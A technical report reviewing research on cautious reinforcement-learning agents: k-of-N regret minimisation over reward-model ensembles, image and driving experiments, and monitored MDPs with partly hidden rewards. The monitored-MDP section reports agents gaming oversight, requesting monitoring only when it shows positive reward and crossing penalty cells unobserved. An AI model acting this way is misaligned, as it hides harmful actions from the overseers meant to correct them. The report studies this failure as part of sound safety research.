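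The benchmarks with experts rely on knowledge of the test tasks. In the grids and video games, the experts are agents trained on those tasks, and the robot arm's expert follows hand-written rules. None of them gets tired or has to help several novices at once. The rehearsal also needs an estimate of how badly the novice will perform after deployment, which nobody would have for a car in its first snowfall. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't bring the undertrained agent's performance close enough to that estimate. Their method of setting thresholds had worked poorly in many of those, so the results from the remaining 19 probably make it look better than it is.

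Leike and colleagues tailored the hidden score in each gridworld, its performance function, to that world, and warn that an agent designed with that function in mind would not count as progress. The scores also reward reaching the goal, so an agent that safely does nothing can score lower than one that reaches it dangerously. Mohammedalamen and colleagues used neither an expert nor a hidden score in their tasks, which include a driving gridworld, and asked whether an agent could learn from rewards alone which actions to fall back on.

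## An algorithm that draws caution from disagreement among reward models

The agent built by Mohammedalamen and colleagues is cautious when reward models trained on the same familiar experience disagree. It has no expert to ask and no prior from its designer about unknown terrain.

For the digit task, the procedure in Mohammedalamen and colleagues works like this:

1. Train an ensemble of 2,000 networks to predict the reward of each action from pictures of digits. Each network sees the pictures in a different order.
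2. Take a new picture, such as a boot, and start with an arbitrary policy.
3. Draw N networks and have each predict the reward of every action.
4. Find the k networks under which the current policy earns the least, and average their predictions.
5. Work out how much more or less each action would have earned than the current policy under that average, and add the result to the action's running total.
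6. Shift the policy towards actions with positive totals, draw another N networks and repeat, for 100 rounds in all.

The agent follows the same procedure for a digit as for a boot, with no separate test for familiarity. The networks nearly agree on a digit, so the worst k predict almost the same rewards as the others and pessimism makes little difference.

The 2,000 networks approximate a Bayesian belief about the reward function, which is usually infeasible to calculate exactly with data as complex as images. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote down a prior for their Lavaland robot, whereas here the prior is implicit in the architecture, the random starting weights and the training procedure. Designers therefore don't have to tell the agent what might be dangerous, but they also can't easily determine what it believes about boots.

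### Choosing actions by regret

Step 6 uses regret matching, a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, and ignores actions whose total is negative. If three actions have totals of +3, +1 and −2, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%.

This rule keeps average regret low in the long run even if an opponent chooses the rewards in every round. The guarantee is useful here because the rewards change in response to the agent. Once the policy moves towards one action, the networks that predict a low reward for that action become the worst ones.

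The pseudocode in the 2025 paper differs slightly from this rule by adding only positive regrets to the totals. That would break the guarantee, because an action that usually loses could still build up a large total from its occasional wins. The proofs rely on the standard rule, which the paper also names when describing its experiments.

### A game against the worst models

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, extends this idea from single choices to long games. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and tested it on poker. The algorithm keeps a separate record of regrets for every decision a player might face. These regrets are "counterfactual" because the algorithm calculates each one as if the player had been trying to reach that decision, even if they rarely do.

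Zinkevich and colleagues showed that keeping each of these regrets low also keeps regret for the whole game low. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, two copies of the algorithm can therefore play each other to approximate a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The researchers used this method to solve simplified versions of Texas Hold'em with up to 10^12 states, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle.

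In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling (2012) applied CFR to an agent that is unsure which MDP it is in. They point out that the policy with the highest expected reward may risk intolerably poor results. Their k-of-N method guards against this by giving the agent an imaginary opponent. As Morrill (2022) describes the game in *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, the opponent draws N possible versions of the task from the agent's beliefs and keeps the k that are worst for the agent's current policy. One of those k, picked at random, sets the rewards for the round. Mohammedalamen and colleagues average the rewards of all k instead, which gives the same result in expectation.

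The designer controls the agent's pessimism by choosing k and N. If k equals N, the opponent has no choice to make and the agent plans for the average. If k is 1 and N is large, the agent plans for something close to the worst case. In between, the method approximates CVaR at the level k/N. CVaR at 5% would consider only the worst 5% of the agent's beliefs, while 1-of-20 has a softer edge, because a random draw of 20 models sometimes contains none from that worst 5%. The following figures show how much of the weight falls where CVaR would put all of it:

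| Setting | Matching part of the belief | Share of the weight on that part |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | All of it | 100% |
| 5-of-10 | Worst half | 88% |
| 1-of-10 | Worst 10% | 65% |
| 1-of-20 | Worst 5% | 64% |
| 10-of-200 | Worst 5% | 88% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues used the first four settings for their image tasks. The last row shows that raising k and N together sharpens the edge, but that setting needs ten times as many models per round as 1-of-20.

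### A picture that might be a seven

Suppose four models look at an unfamiliar picture. All of them predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, the eleventh action. For calling the picture a "seven", they predict 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. If the agent draws all four models every round, its choice depends on k:

| k | Average reward for "seven" under the worst k models | Reward for help | Better action |
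|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | Help |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Help |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | Help |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | "Seven" |

With k = 2, say the agent starts by choosing each action half the time. It does worst under the last two models, where "seven" averages 0.05 and the policy averages 0.15. The regret is therefore −0.10 for "seven" and +0.10 for help. Only help has a positive total regret, so in the next round the agent always asks for help.

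It may not settle there immediately. A policy that always asks for help earns 0.25 under every model, so all four models tie for worst. If the algorithm picks the two that favour "seven", under which that answer averages 0.75, the total for "seven" rises to 0.40 while the total for help stays at 0.10. The next policy answers "seven" 80% of the time. The models unfavourable to "seven" then count again and pull the policy back towards help over the next few rounds. If the same tie recurs and breaks the same way, the policy answers "seven" only about 38% of the time, because help has built up a larger total by then.

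Real networks would not tie exactly, but something similar could happen. When the agent always asks for help, tiny differences in the networks' predictions for that action determine which networks count as worst, and those differences may have nothing to do with "seven". The policy from any one round can therefore be a poor guide to the eventual result.

### When hedging beats asking

A robust agent may guess instead of asking for help when its models disagree. Suppose that, for a picture of a digit, half the models assign a reward of 1 to answering "three" and 0 to answering "eight", while the other half do the reverse. Always giving the same answer earns 0 under half the models, but choosing between the two with a coin toss has an expected reward of 0.5 under every model, twice the reward for asking. The agent's level of pessimism makes no difference to the value of the coin toss, because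 its expected reward is the same under every model.

Asking for help becomes the robust choice only when the ensemble is more divided than this. If the models are split evenly among m digits, choosing one of those digits at random earns 1/m under every model. This is better than asking for help when m is two or three, equal when m is four, and worse when m is five or more.

This behaviour follows from ranking the models by how well the whole *policy* does. If each action were judged separately, as in the boot example at the start of this report, both "three" and "eight" would look terrible. The behaviour also fits the definition of caution as aversion to what the agent does not know, rather than to chance, because tossing a coin replaces unknown odds with known ones.

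Still, the hedge depends on how good the models are. If the picture shows a boot, "three" and "eight" may both be wrong, and choosing between them at random protects against neither mistake. Most people would not call a car cautious if it swerved left or right at random because its models disagreed about where the danger was.

The ranking also depends on how many situations the policy has to cover. If the agent plans for 10,000 pictures at once, the algorithm ranks each model by the policy's average reward over all of them. A model that predicts disaster for one picture of a boot may not be selected if it predicts high rewards for the others. Planning for one picture at a time lets the algorithm select the models that predict the lowest reward for that picture, which makes the agent considerably more cautious.

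### Why the models agree about help

The example assumes that every model predicts 0.25 for help, even on a picture unlike anything in training. The explanation Mohammedalamen and colleagues gave in 2021 depends on training that favours small weights.

The usual way to create such a preference is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. But both versions of the paper report a weight decay of zero for the image networks. The driving networks had a small weight decay of 10^(−5), but no action in the driving task gives the same reward in every state. The 2025 version omits the argument.

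The data alone may produce most of the agreement. In the image networks, the predicted reward for help is a weighted sum of 15 internal features plus a constant. The features take many different values across the 60,000 pictures of digits, but the sum must always equal 0.25. If the features vary independently, the only exact solution is to give each a weight of zero and set the constant to 0.25. The network then predicts the same reward for a boot, whatever random weights it started with. The reward for "seven" depends on the picture, so a constant prediction cannot fit it.

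This explanation has a gap. A feature might be zero for every digit but active for a boot. Without weight decay, training on digits would leave that feature's weight at its random starting value, so the networks could disagree about asking for help. In practice, the disagreement cannot be large for most pictures of clothing, because the most pessimistic agent usually asks for help when it plans for one such picture at a time.

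### Tasks that never end

Unlike the digit task, which involves a single choice, driving requires a long series of choices with no natural end. CFR was designed for games that finish. Chen and Bowling's version allowed a simpler record when only the rewards are uncertain, but it still treated the same state at different times as separate decisions. With 1,000 states and 100 time steps, the agent would need up to 100,000 records, and a task without a final step would need infinitely many.

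Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved that one record per state is enough, provided the agent knows the transition probabilities and discounts future rewards. They replace counterfactual regret with advantage, which measures how much better it would be to take action *a* once in state *s* and then return to the current policy π:

ρ_s(a, π) = q_s(a, π) − v_s(π).

Here v_s(π) is the value of following π from state s, and q_s(a, π) is the value of taking *a* first. Both are scaled by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

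The proof builds on a result by Kakade from 2003, which relates the values of two policies:

v_s(π′) − v_s(π) = E[ρ_S(A, π)] / (1 − γ).

The expectation E is an average over the states S that π′ visits and the actions A it takes there, with later visits given less weight. If a rival policy does better overall, it must take better actions in at least some of the states it visits. So if the agent's policy leaves no action with a large total advantage in any state, no rival policy can have a large total advantage either.

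Regret matching keeps the total advantage of any action after T rounds at or below C_T = 2U√(|A|T), where U is the largest possible size of a reward and |A| is the number of actions. Total regret against any fixed policy is then at most C_T/(1 − γ). C_T grows only with the square root of T, so the average regret per round goes to zero as T increases.

The agent also has to allow for the models being drawn at random and for the worst k depending on its policy. This dependence helps the proof, because a rival scores at least as well on the agent's worst k models as on its own worst k. So if the rival has little advantage on the agent's worst models, it cannot be much more robust than the agent.

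The final theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − p, the best of the T policies comes within

ε_T = C_T/((1 − γ)T) + 4U√(2 ln(1/p)/T)

of the most robust policy possible. A policy picked at random from the T rounds comes within ε_T/q with probability at least (1 − p)(1 − q). Morrill credits a 2005 paper by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour with analysing what is effectively the same algorithm for tasks that maximise average reward, before CFR had a name.

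### How much the theorem guarantees

The experiments used 100 rounds, which is far too few for the theorem to say anything useful about them. In the digit task there are 11 actions, rewards of at most 1 and no future rewards to consider, so the first term of ε_T is

2√(11/100) ≈ 0.66.

A small improvement in Morrill's analysis lowers this only to 0.63. Asking for help is worth 0.25 when it is the most robust choice, so even a policy that earned nothing would be within 0.66 of the best. For 95% confidence, the second term adds 0.98, for a total of 1.64, although rewards in this task only range from 0 to 1.

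Getting the total down to 0.1 would take about 27,000 rounds, which means training 540,000 networks at 20 new ones per round. Drawing repeatedly from the 2,000 existing networks would take far less computation, and the theorem would then cover robustness to the belief that those 2,000 represent.

The bound is even looser for the driving task, which has five actions and a discount factor of 0.99. After 100 rounds, the first term is about 22 times the largest possible difference between any two policies. Reducing it to 5% of that difference would take 20 million rounds, or more than a year at the reported speed of about three minutes per 100 rounds.

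The experiments also differ from the theorem in using the last policy from the 100 rounds, while the theorem covers the best one or one picked at random. As the "seven" example shows, the last policy can reflect a temporary swing.

The evidence that the method converged therefore comes from plots of each policy's value from round to round. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that the value levels off quickly, with little variation between runs, and conclude that more rounds or repetitions would not change the results substantially. This is reasonable evidence that the process settled, but it does not show how far the policy is from the best one. For a single picture, this would be easy to check, because finding the policy with the best CVaR over 2,000 fixed models is a small linear programme that a computer can solve exactly.

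The repeated runs also use the same 2,000 networks and differ only in the order in which the algorithm draws them. Their agreement shows that the order hardly matters, but a newly trained ensemble could still lead to different behaviour.

### What the method needs

Almost all the computation goes into training the ensemble. Each experiment trains up to 2,000 networks, with up to 20 in each of 100 rounds. Each image experiment took about 50 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), or about a minute and a half per network. The driving networks took roughly 25 minutes each on an ordinary processor, for a total of 833 hours, even though the driving world is tiny.

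Planning would also take more computation in a larger world. The algorithm stores a separate set of action probabilities for every state, and to find the worst k models it must calculate exactly how well the current policy does under each of the N models. In the driving task it did this by repeatedly sweeping over all the states until no value changed by more than a millionth. Mohammedalamen and colleagues mention a shortcut, which is to calculate once how often the policy visits each state and then use those frequencies to evaluate every reward model in a single pass. That still requires a list of all the states, which a car with cameras would not have.

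A second network could replace the table by estimating regrets for states the agent has not listed. Morrill describes a version of CFR that does this, with a regret bound that grows with the network's errors. According to the 2021 paper, other algorithms for robustness to epistemic uncertainty could also replace k-of-N CFR, as long as they use a suitable belief.

The assumption that transition probabilities are known is harder to remove. To plan in the new driving world, the agent needs to know in advance that obstacles can appear on the road and how likely each next state is. It only has to work out that hitting them there might be bad. If the transitions are also uncertain, a sound algorithm apparently has to consider policies that depend on the entire history, and the number of such policies grows enormously with the length of the task.

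Even with unlimited computation, the agent can only be cautious about things its models disagree on. If 1% of the networks predict a disaster, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. But if no network predicts the disaster, sampling more does not help. For example, nearly all the networks classify the letter O as a zero, and even the most pessimistic agent does not ask for help with it.

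The same weakness affects the agent's fallback actions. The models agree about the reward for help because it never varied in training, and they would still agree if help became unavailable. Likewise, a car that has only braked safely on dry roads might have 2,000 models that all predict that braking hard is safe on ice.

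## Results on a sequence of tasks where the cautious action is ever harder to spot

Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested their algorithm on five tasks. In the first, one action is safe in every situation. In the last, the agent has to plan several moves ahead to avoid a crash.

The experiments on the four image tasks compared a very pessimistic setting, 1-of-20, with 1-of-10, 5-of-10 and 10-of-10, the last of which plans for the average of the reward models. They also included a baseline with no caution, which lets each of the 2,000 networks choose the action it predicts will earn the most, then averages the results over the networks.

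### Asking for help with a boot

The first task is the digit task from earlier, in which naming a digit correctly earns 1, naming it wrongly earns 0, and asking for help earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or handwritten letters. In one version, it makes a single plan for the whole set of new pictures, each equally likely to appear. In the other, it plans for each picture separately, ignoring the others.

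On clothing, 1-of-20 asked for help 29% of the time when the agent planned for all the pictures together and 89% of the time when it planned for each picture alone. On letters, the rates were 3% to 6% when it planned for them together, depending on the setting, and 68% for 1-of-20 when it planned for each alone. The 89% and 68% rates are 46 and 69 times the baseline's, which implies that the baseline asked for help about 1.9% of the time on clothing and 1.0% on letters.

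A small example shows why the two versions differ so much. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 0.9 for naming a digit when shown a boot and 0.1 when shown a sandal, and a second model predicts the reverse. If the agent plans for both pictures together, naming a digit averages 0.5 under either model, so even the most pessimistic agent prefers it to the 0.25 for help. If the agent plans for the boot alone, the second model predicts only 0.1, so help is the better choice. Over thousands of pictures, each model's overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, so pessimism has little effect.

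Planning for one picture is closer to a car's situation when it meets snow, since good results on other roads don't make up for a crash on this one. But 29% is the fairer figure for an agent that must use one policy for everything it might meet.

When it planned for each letter alone, the 1-of-20 agent mistook almost every O for a 0, about 80% of S's for a 5 and of I's for a 1, and about 70% of Z's for a 2 and of L's for a 1. It asked for help with at least about half the examples of every other letter. Mohammedalamen and colleagues include J among the letters that can be mistaken for digits, but in their heatmap the agent asks for help with about 90% of J's.

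The heatmap, the main text and the appendix to the May 2025 version all show that the policies are less likely to ask for help with letters that look like digits. This is overgeneralisation, since the agent is most confident where a letter resembles something it was rewarded for naming. An appendix to the journal version reverses the pattern, describing the policies as *more* likely to ask about these letters, which would be reassuring because it would mean the agent was noticing ambiguity. A second appendix passage gets the letters right but attributes the pattern to planning for all letters together, where the agent hardly ever asks.

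The designers also varied the reward for asking for help. At 0.1 the cautious agents asked less often about unfamiliar pictures, and at 0.5 they asked almost every time. This is what the expected rewards would suggest. At 0.5, asking does as well as guessing when the models are evenly split between only two digits. At 0.1, guessing does at least as well even when they are split among all ten, so the agent has reason to ask only if some models predict low rewards for every digit. The 89% therefore depends on the reward for help as well as on the agent's uncertainty. At every reward level, agents with more pessimistic settings still asked more often than those with less pessimistic ones.

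### Low stakes in place of a safe action

The second task removes the help action. The ten remaining actions still name the digits 0 to 9, but the reward and the penalty now grow with the digit named. Naming digit *a* earns *a* + 1 if correct and −(*a* + 2)/9 if wrong.

| Action | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average for a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | +1 | −0.22 | −0.1 |
| "4" | +5 | −0.67 | −0.1 |
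| "9" | +10 | −1.22 | −0.1 |

The last column is the same for every action. If all ten digits are equally likely, a blind guess is right one time in ten, so it earns on average

(*a* + 1)/10 − (9/10) × (*a* + 2)/9 = (*a* + 1 − *a* − 2)/10 = −0.1.

An agent that knows nothing about the picture therefore can't gain or lose on average, whichever digit it chooses. Its choice only changes how much is at stake, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues count lower digits as more cautious.

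The rewards push an agent that plans for the average towards high digits. Suppose four of its five models classify a picture as a 0 and the fifth classifies it as a 9. Answering "9" has an average reward of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1.22, or about 1.02, while answering "0" averages only 0.76. The first agent therefore answers "9", although four of its five models predict a loss. An agent that plans for the worst of the five models answers "0" about 90% of the time and "9" about 10%, which earns about 0.78 whichever model is right.

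On clothing, 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 chose lower digits on average than the settings without pessimism, whether planning for all pictures together or for each alone. The differences were smaller when planning for all letters together, but the settings kept the same order. For the letter E, 1-of-20 chose "8" about half the time when planning for all letters together. When planning for E alone, it chose "8" about 10% of the time and "0" about 40%.

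Even there the agent did not settle on "0", which may have been reasonable. Suppose its models are spread so widely that any of the ten digits could be right. Always answering "0" then loses 0.22 if the picture shows any other digit. The policy with the best worst case mixes all ten answers, from "0" about 33% of the time down to "9" about 4%, and loses 0.1 whatever the digit is. Its average answer is about 2.5.

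That mixture makes sense only if the picture shows a digit. If it shows a boot, and every answer counts as wrong, the mixture loses 0.50 per picture, while always answering "0" loses 0.22. Training only on digits does little to prepare networks for this case, because one of the ten answers was right in every training example.

Training also had to be adjusted for this task. The rewards for "9" span a range about nine times as wide as those for "0", so the squared errors on "9" could be about 84 times as large and dominate what the network learns. To compensate, Mohammedalamen and colleagues weighted errors on action *a* by 1/(*a* + 1)². This weighting carries no information about danger, but it is tuned to this task, and a designer with a less regular reward function would have to find an equivalent.

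### Help that is sometimes unavailable

The third task keeps the rising stakes and brings back the help action, along with an input that shows whether help is available. When help is available, asking for it earns 1/20, which is better than any wrong answer and worse than any right one. When help is unavailable, asking earns −11/9, as bad as wrongly answering "9". The agent can no longer rely on one action everywhere and has to check the input first.

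When help was available, agents with *k* smaller than *N* asked for it much more often than agents without pessimism, on both clothing and letters. When help was unavailable, they never asked and moved to lower digits instead. For letters planned one at a time, the heatmap for 1-of-20 implies that the agent asked for help about 75% of the time when it was available.

The agent was more cautious about the letter S when the stakes were higher. With the same setting in the first task, it asked for help with only about 10% of S's and called most of the rest a 5. Here it asked for help with about 80%. A wrong "5" had no penalty in the first task but now has a penalty of 0.78, so the few models that doubt the answer probably have more influence on the decision.

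Mohammedalamen and colleagues again varied the reward for help, this time from 1/50 to 1/5, and the agents asked more often as it rose.

This task shows that the agent can learn when a fallback works, provided that training includes cases where it works and cases where it doesn't. The signal took both values during training, with rewards for each, so the agent could learn what each value meant. The agent did not have to notice that a fallback had stopped working for some new reason, as a driver does when the brakes fail.

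### Too little experience to be cautious

An agent that learns caution should be less cautious when it has little experience. To test this, Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the digits (600, 6,000 and 60,000 pictures). They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, so that the agent could not learn from a single example that asking for help always gives the same average reward.

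They report that with 1% of the data, making the agent more pessimistic did not make it cautious. They attribute this to the ensemble having too little data to learn that help brings a small but steady reward.

The networks probably failed to learn that the picture makes no difference to the reward for help. Estimating the average reward can't have been the difficulty, because the mean of 600 rewards with this much noise is accurate to about 0.004. But each of the 600 pictures was used 10,000 times in training, compared with 100 times for each picture in the full set, which gave the networks ample opportunity to memorise the noise in its rewards. Networks that have done this will predict different rewards for help on a boot, just as they do for "3" or "8". Pessimism then counts against asking for help too, leaving the agent without a dependable fallback.

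When letters are planned one at a time, the heatmap shows 1-of-20 asking for help with roughly a quarter of them, compared with less than a tenth for the baseline, so "no caution" is slightly too strong. With 10% of the data, 1-of-20 asked for help with about 70% of them.

Caution did not keep growing with more data, and the link between pessimism and asking for help was stronger with 10% of the data than with all of it. With 10%, the networks had presumably learned the value of asking for help but still disagreed a good deal about everything else. With the full set, they agreed on more pictures, including some they should have been uncertain about.

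### What caution costs on familiar digits

An agent that always asks for help would look perfectly cautious on clothing, so its behaviour on ordinary digits matters too. The table compares the most pessimistic setting with 10-of-10 when each plans for one digit at a time. The "wrong" columns are 100% minus the percentages of correct answers and requests for help.

| Task | 1-of-20: correct | 1-of-20: help | 1-of-20: wrong | 10-of-10: correct | 10-of-10: wrong |
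|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, help worth 0.1 | 98.83% | 0.00% | 1.17% | 99.39% | 0.61% |
| First task, help worth 0.25 | 96.87% | 2.83% | 0.30% | 99.39% | 0.59% |
| First task, help worth 0.5 | 92.37% | 7.63% | 0.00% | 99.10% | 0.38% |
| Third task, help available | 84.13% | 10.42% | 5.45% | 99.28% | 0.65% |
| Third task, help unavailable | 88.54% | 0.00% | 11.46% | 99.31% | 0.69% |
| Noisy rewards, 1% of data | 86.96% | 5.80% | 7.24% | 96.11% | 3.60% |
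| Noisy rewards, 10% of data | 88.78% | 9.08% | 2.14% | 98.68% | 1.21% |
| Noisy rewards, all data | 96.61% | 2.47% | 0.92% | 99.37% | 0.61% |

In the standard version of the first task, caution lowers reward modestly. Out of 10,000 digits, 1-of-20 makes 29 fewer mistakes than 10-of-10 but asks for help 281 more times, and its average reward is about 0.976, compared with 0.994 for 10-of-10. When the agent plans for all digits together, this loss almost disappears, and the agent identifies 99.35% of digits correctly and asks for help on 0.03%.

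Mohammedalamen and colleagues state that even their two most robust policies asked for help with familiar images less than 2% of the time. This is true of the 1-of-10 policy (1.72%) but not of the 1-of-20 policy (2.83%).

Accuracy falls in the first three rows as the reward for help rises, from 98.83% to 96.87% to 92.37%, although the paper says it improved. It did improve on the digits the agent chose to answer, from 98.83% to 99.69% to 100%. The agent seems to have replaced doubtful answers with requests for help, along with many answers that would have been right. The figures for the highest reward need some care, because in the same set of results the correct answers and requests for help for 5-of-10 add up to 100.88%.

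Performance suffers much more on the third task. With help unavailable, 1-of-20 gets more than one familiar digit in ten wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for 10-of-10. Presumably 1-of-20 moves to a lower digit whenever a few models rate a higher one poorly, so it accepts a likely small loss to avoid an unlikely larger one, even on familiar digits.

This casts doubt on the claim that all policies label nearly all familiar digits correctly in the second task. Mohammedalamen and colleagues give no figures for this claim. But the third task without help is the second task plus one action that no agent should take, so the most pessimistic agent probably loses a similar amount of accuracy on familiar digits in both tasks when it plans for single pictures.

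We can't tell from the non-cautious baseline how much of this loss comes from pessimism, because its figures for the third task almost exactly match its figures for 1% and 10% of the data in the noisy task. The match suggests a copying error, so the comparison with 10-of-10 is safer.

In the noisy task with 1% of the data, pessimism doubled the number of mistakes. Planning for the worst case makes an agent without a reliable fallback more erratic and no safer.

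### Obstacles move onto the road

The last task is a small driving world modelled on DeepMind's gridworlds. The car travels up a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side, at a speed from 0 to 3 spaces per step. It can speed up, brake, cruise or, if it is moving, change lane to the left or right. It sees two spaces ahead, so at top speed it can reach a space that was out of sight when it chose its move.

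The reward is +1 for each space the car moves forward, −2 for each space off the road, and −2 times the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only on the shoulders in the familiar world, but they can also appear on the road in the novel world.

Reward models that fit everything the car has experienced can still give different predictions for obstacles on the road. One might have learned that a collision subtracts twice the car's speed from the reward anywhere, and another that it does so only off the road. At full speed on the road, the first predicts a reward of 3 − 6 = −3 for a step with a collision, and the second predicts the usual +3.

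Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried six settings from 1-of-20 to 20-of-20. With more pessimistic settings, the car drove more slowly in the novel world, hit obstacles less often, and was going more slowly when it did hit one. Cars without pessimism drove at full speed almost all the time, as they had in the familiar world.

These rewards don't make it obvious that the car should slow down. Suppose the first model is right and a share *p* of steps end in a collision. A car at speed *v* then receives an average reward of *v*(1 − 2*p*) per step. If fewer than half the steps end in collisions, driving faster increases the reward unless it also makes collisions more likely. Collisions do become more likely at speed 3, where the car can drive beyond what it can see. Some models may also predict penalties on the road that are worse than any on the shoulder. Either way, the agent has to connect its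 current speed with what it can avoid a moment later, which none of the image tasks requires.

Of the five tasks, this is the closest to the car on snow, but the danger is partly signalled, because the agent has already received penalties for hitting obstacles. Only the obstacles' position is new. The equivalent on snow would be a car that had already skidded on icy verges and now met ice on the road.

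### Judging caution without a right answer

Mohammedalamen and colleagues have no rewards to judge by in the novel settings, so they treat more requests for help, lower digits and slower driving as signs of caution. These are reasonable readings, but they don't show when an agent has become too cautious. An agent that asked for help with every letter, or a car that never moved, would score better than theirs.

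Liaw and Plaut avoid this problem by defining a reward for acting as well as for abstaining, so an agent builds up regret if it abstains too often or acts too rashly. They can define the reward because they are proving theorems about a formal model. A designer who knew the reward for driving on snow could train the car on it.

Still, experimenters could keep a score that the agent never sees, as DeepMind did in its gridworlds. For pictures of clothing, the natural choice is to count every named digit as wrong. In the first task, 1-of-20 would then score about 0.22 per picture, out of a possible 0.25, when it plans for each picture separately, and the baseline would score less than 0.01. In the second task, an agent whose average answer is *m* would lose (*m* + 2)/9 per picture, so the average digit that Mohammedalamen and colleagues report is already a score of this kind. Letters are harder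 to score, since people could disagree about whether calling an O a zero is a mistake. The driving task needs the least interpretation, because collisions are harmful and easy to count.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also give no rule for choosing *k* and *N*, leaving the choice to the practitioner because applications differ in how much caution they need. A designer can't tune these numbers on unforeseen dangers, but could measure how much each setting reduces performance in familiar situations and choose the most pessimistic one whose reduction is acceptable. By that test, 1-of-20 might suit the first task but not the third.

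A larger weakness is that the only outside baseline ignores uncertainty altogether. The results therefore show that using the ensemble's disagreement is better than discarding it, but not that this algorithm uses it better than a simpler one would.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain why they left out the alternatives. A novelty detector can flag a boot as unfamiliar, but from the second task onwards the agent has no designated safe action to take in response. Methods that answer "I don't know" have the same problem, and constrained methods need the danger specified in advance. Most risk-averse methods guard against chance, which Mohammedalamen and colleagues say is absent from these tasks. One earlier method that optimised CVaR within a single training environment produced little caution when its developers later altered that environment.

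The argument about novelty detectors is convincing for the second task but doesn't apply to the first, where a designer could pair a detector with the help action. Mohammedalamen and colleagues concede that building in such knowledge would be easy and effective there. Their agent amounts to a detector that catches 89% of clothing and wrongly flags 2.83% of digits, so comparing it with a novelty detector would have been simple.

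Their argument about risk-averse methods depends on the tasks having no randomness. They describe all their environments as deterministic, yet the driving agent uses transition probabilities to average over several possible next states. A risk-averse method could therefore behave differently from the baseline in the driving task.

The most informative missing comparison would use the same 2,000 networks with a simpler rule, such as taking the action whose worst few predictions are best. For a single picture, this rule differs from *k*-of-*N* mainly in that it never hedges by mixing its answers. If it asked for help with just as many pictures of clothing and mislabelled fewer digits, the agent's caution would be due to the ensemble rather than to the game against the worst models.

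## Experiments in which the agent sees rewards only some of the time

The agents in the digit and driving tasks saw every reward during training and none afterwards. Many real agents would see rewards only some of the time. A robot that waters house plants might get praise or criticism from its owner in the evening but none during the day, when the owner is out. The plants still need water then, and spilling it on the floor is still bad.

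*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of this situation, the monitored MDP, which combines an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary MDP that produces a reward at every step. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward, and has its own states (the owner is home or out), actions (call the owner over) and rewards (a penalty for bothering them). When the reward is hidden, the agent receives the symbol ⊥ instead of a number. The agent must maximise the total of the environment and monitor rewards, including those it never sees.

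The monitor cannot change the environment's reward, so the robot gains nothing by spilling water where nobody is looking or by breaking a sensor. The main guarantees also require a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or ⊥ (no reward visible). The absent-supervisor gridworld does not meet this condition, because an unsupervised agent there sees a reward that leaves out the penalty.

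### What to put in place of a missing reward

A learning algorithm needs a rule for handling ⊥, which marks an unseen reward. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. Moving between B and C earns 1 in one direction and loses 1 in the other. Moving between A and B loses 10 in one direction and earns 2 in the other. The agent can choose, without penalty, whether to be monitored on each move. If it treats ⊥ as zero, it can ask for monitoring only on the move that earns 2. The round trip between A and B then appears to earn 2 when it really loses 8, and the agent repeats it forever.

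The same thing happened in a 3-by-3 gridworld where the goal gave a reward of 1, some cells gave −10 and monitoring gave −0.2 per step. Agents that treated ⊥ as zero walked through the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when it would show them a positive reward.

If every step with a hidden reward is discarded, the agent learns how to behave only while it is monitored. In the gridworld, such agents requested monitoring at every step, although each request carried a penalty. In a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, they moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

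Parisi and colleagues had more success with a reward model. The agent records the average reward it has seen for each action in each state of the environment, whatever the monitor was doing, and uses that average whenever the real reward is hidden. The agent learned the best policy in all three versions of the gridworld. Parisi and colleagues also proved that this method converges to an optimal policy in any finite monitored MDP with a truthful monitor, provided the agent can get from any state to any other and can see every reward under some circumstances.

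### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless cases

The last condition fails if the owner never watches the robot in one of the rooms. Parisi and colleagues call two reward functions indistinguishable if nothing the agent could ever observe would tell them apart. They use this idea to define three classes:

- In a solvable monitored MDP, at least one policy is optimal under every indistinguishable reward function.
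- In an unsolvable one, no policy is optimal under all of them, so the agent can never know whether its policy is the best.
- In a hopeless one, which is an extreme case of unsolvable, every policy is optimal under at least one of them.

The robot's task is solvable if the owner sometimes watches it in every room. If the owner never watches it in the conservatory, the task is unsolvable, because the robot's experience can't rule out that watering those plants is a mistake. If the owner never gives any feedback, the task is hopeless. By this definition, the car's first snowfall is hopeless taken on its own, and the car can only do better by using something it learned elsewhere.

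### From a table to a neural network

A table of averages can't apply what is learned in one state to another, because each entry covers only one state. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table with a neural network and tested it on a simulated plant-watering robot.

The robot moves around a 10-by-10 room with eight plants. Each plant starts fully dry and needs watering twice. Each useful watering earns 1, watering a wet plant loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. At each step there is a 5% chance that one plant becomes drier. An episode lasts 100 steps. The room has more than 10^21 possible states, far too many to store in a table.

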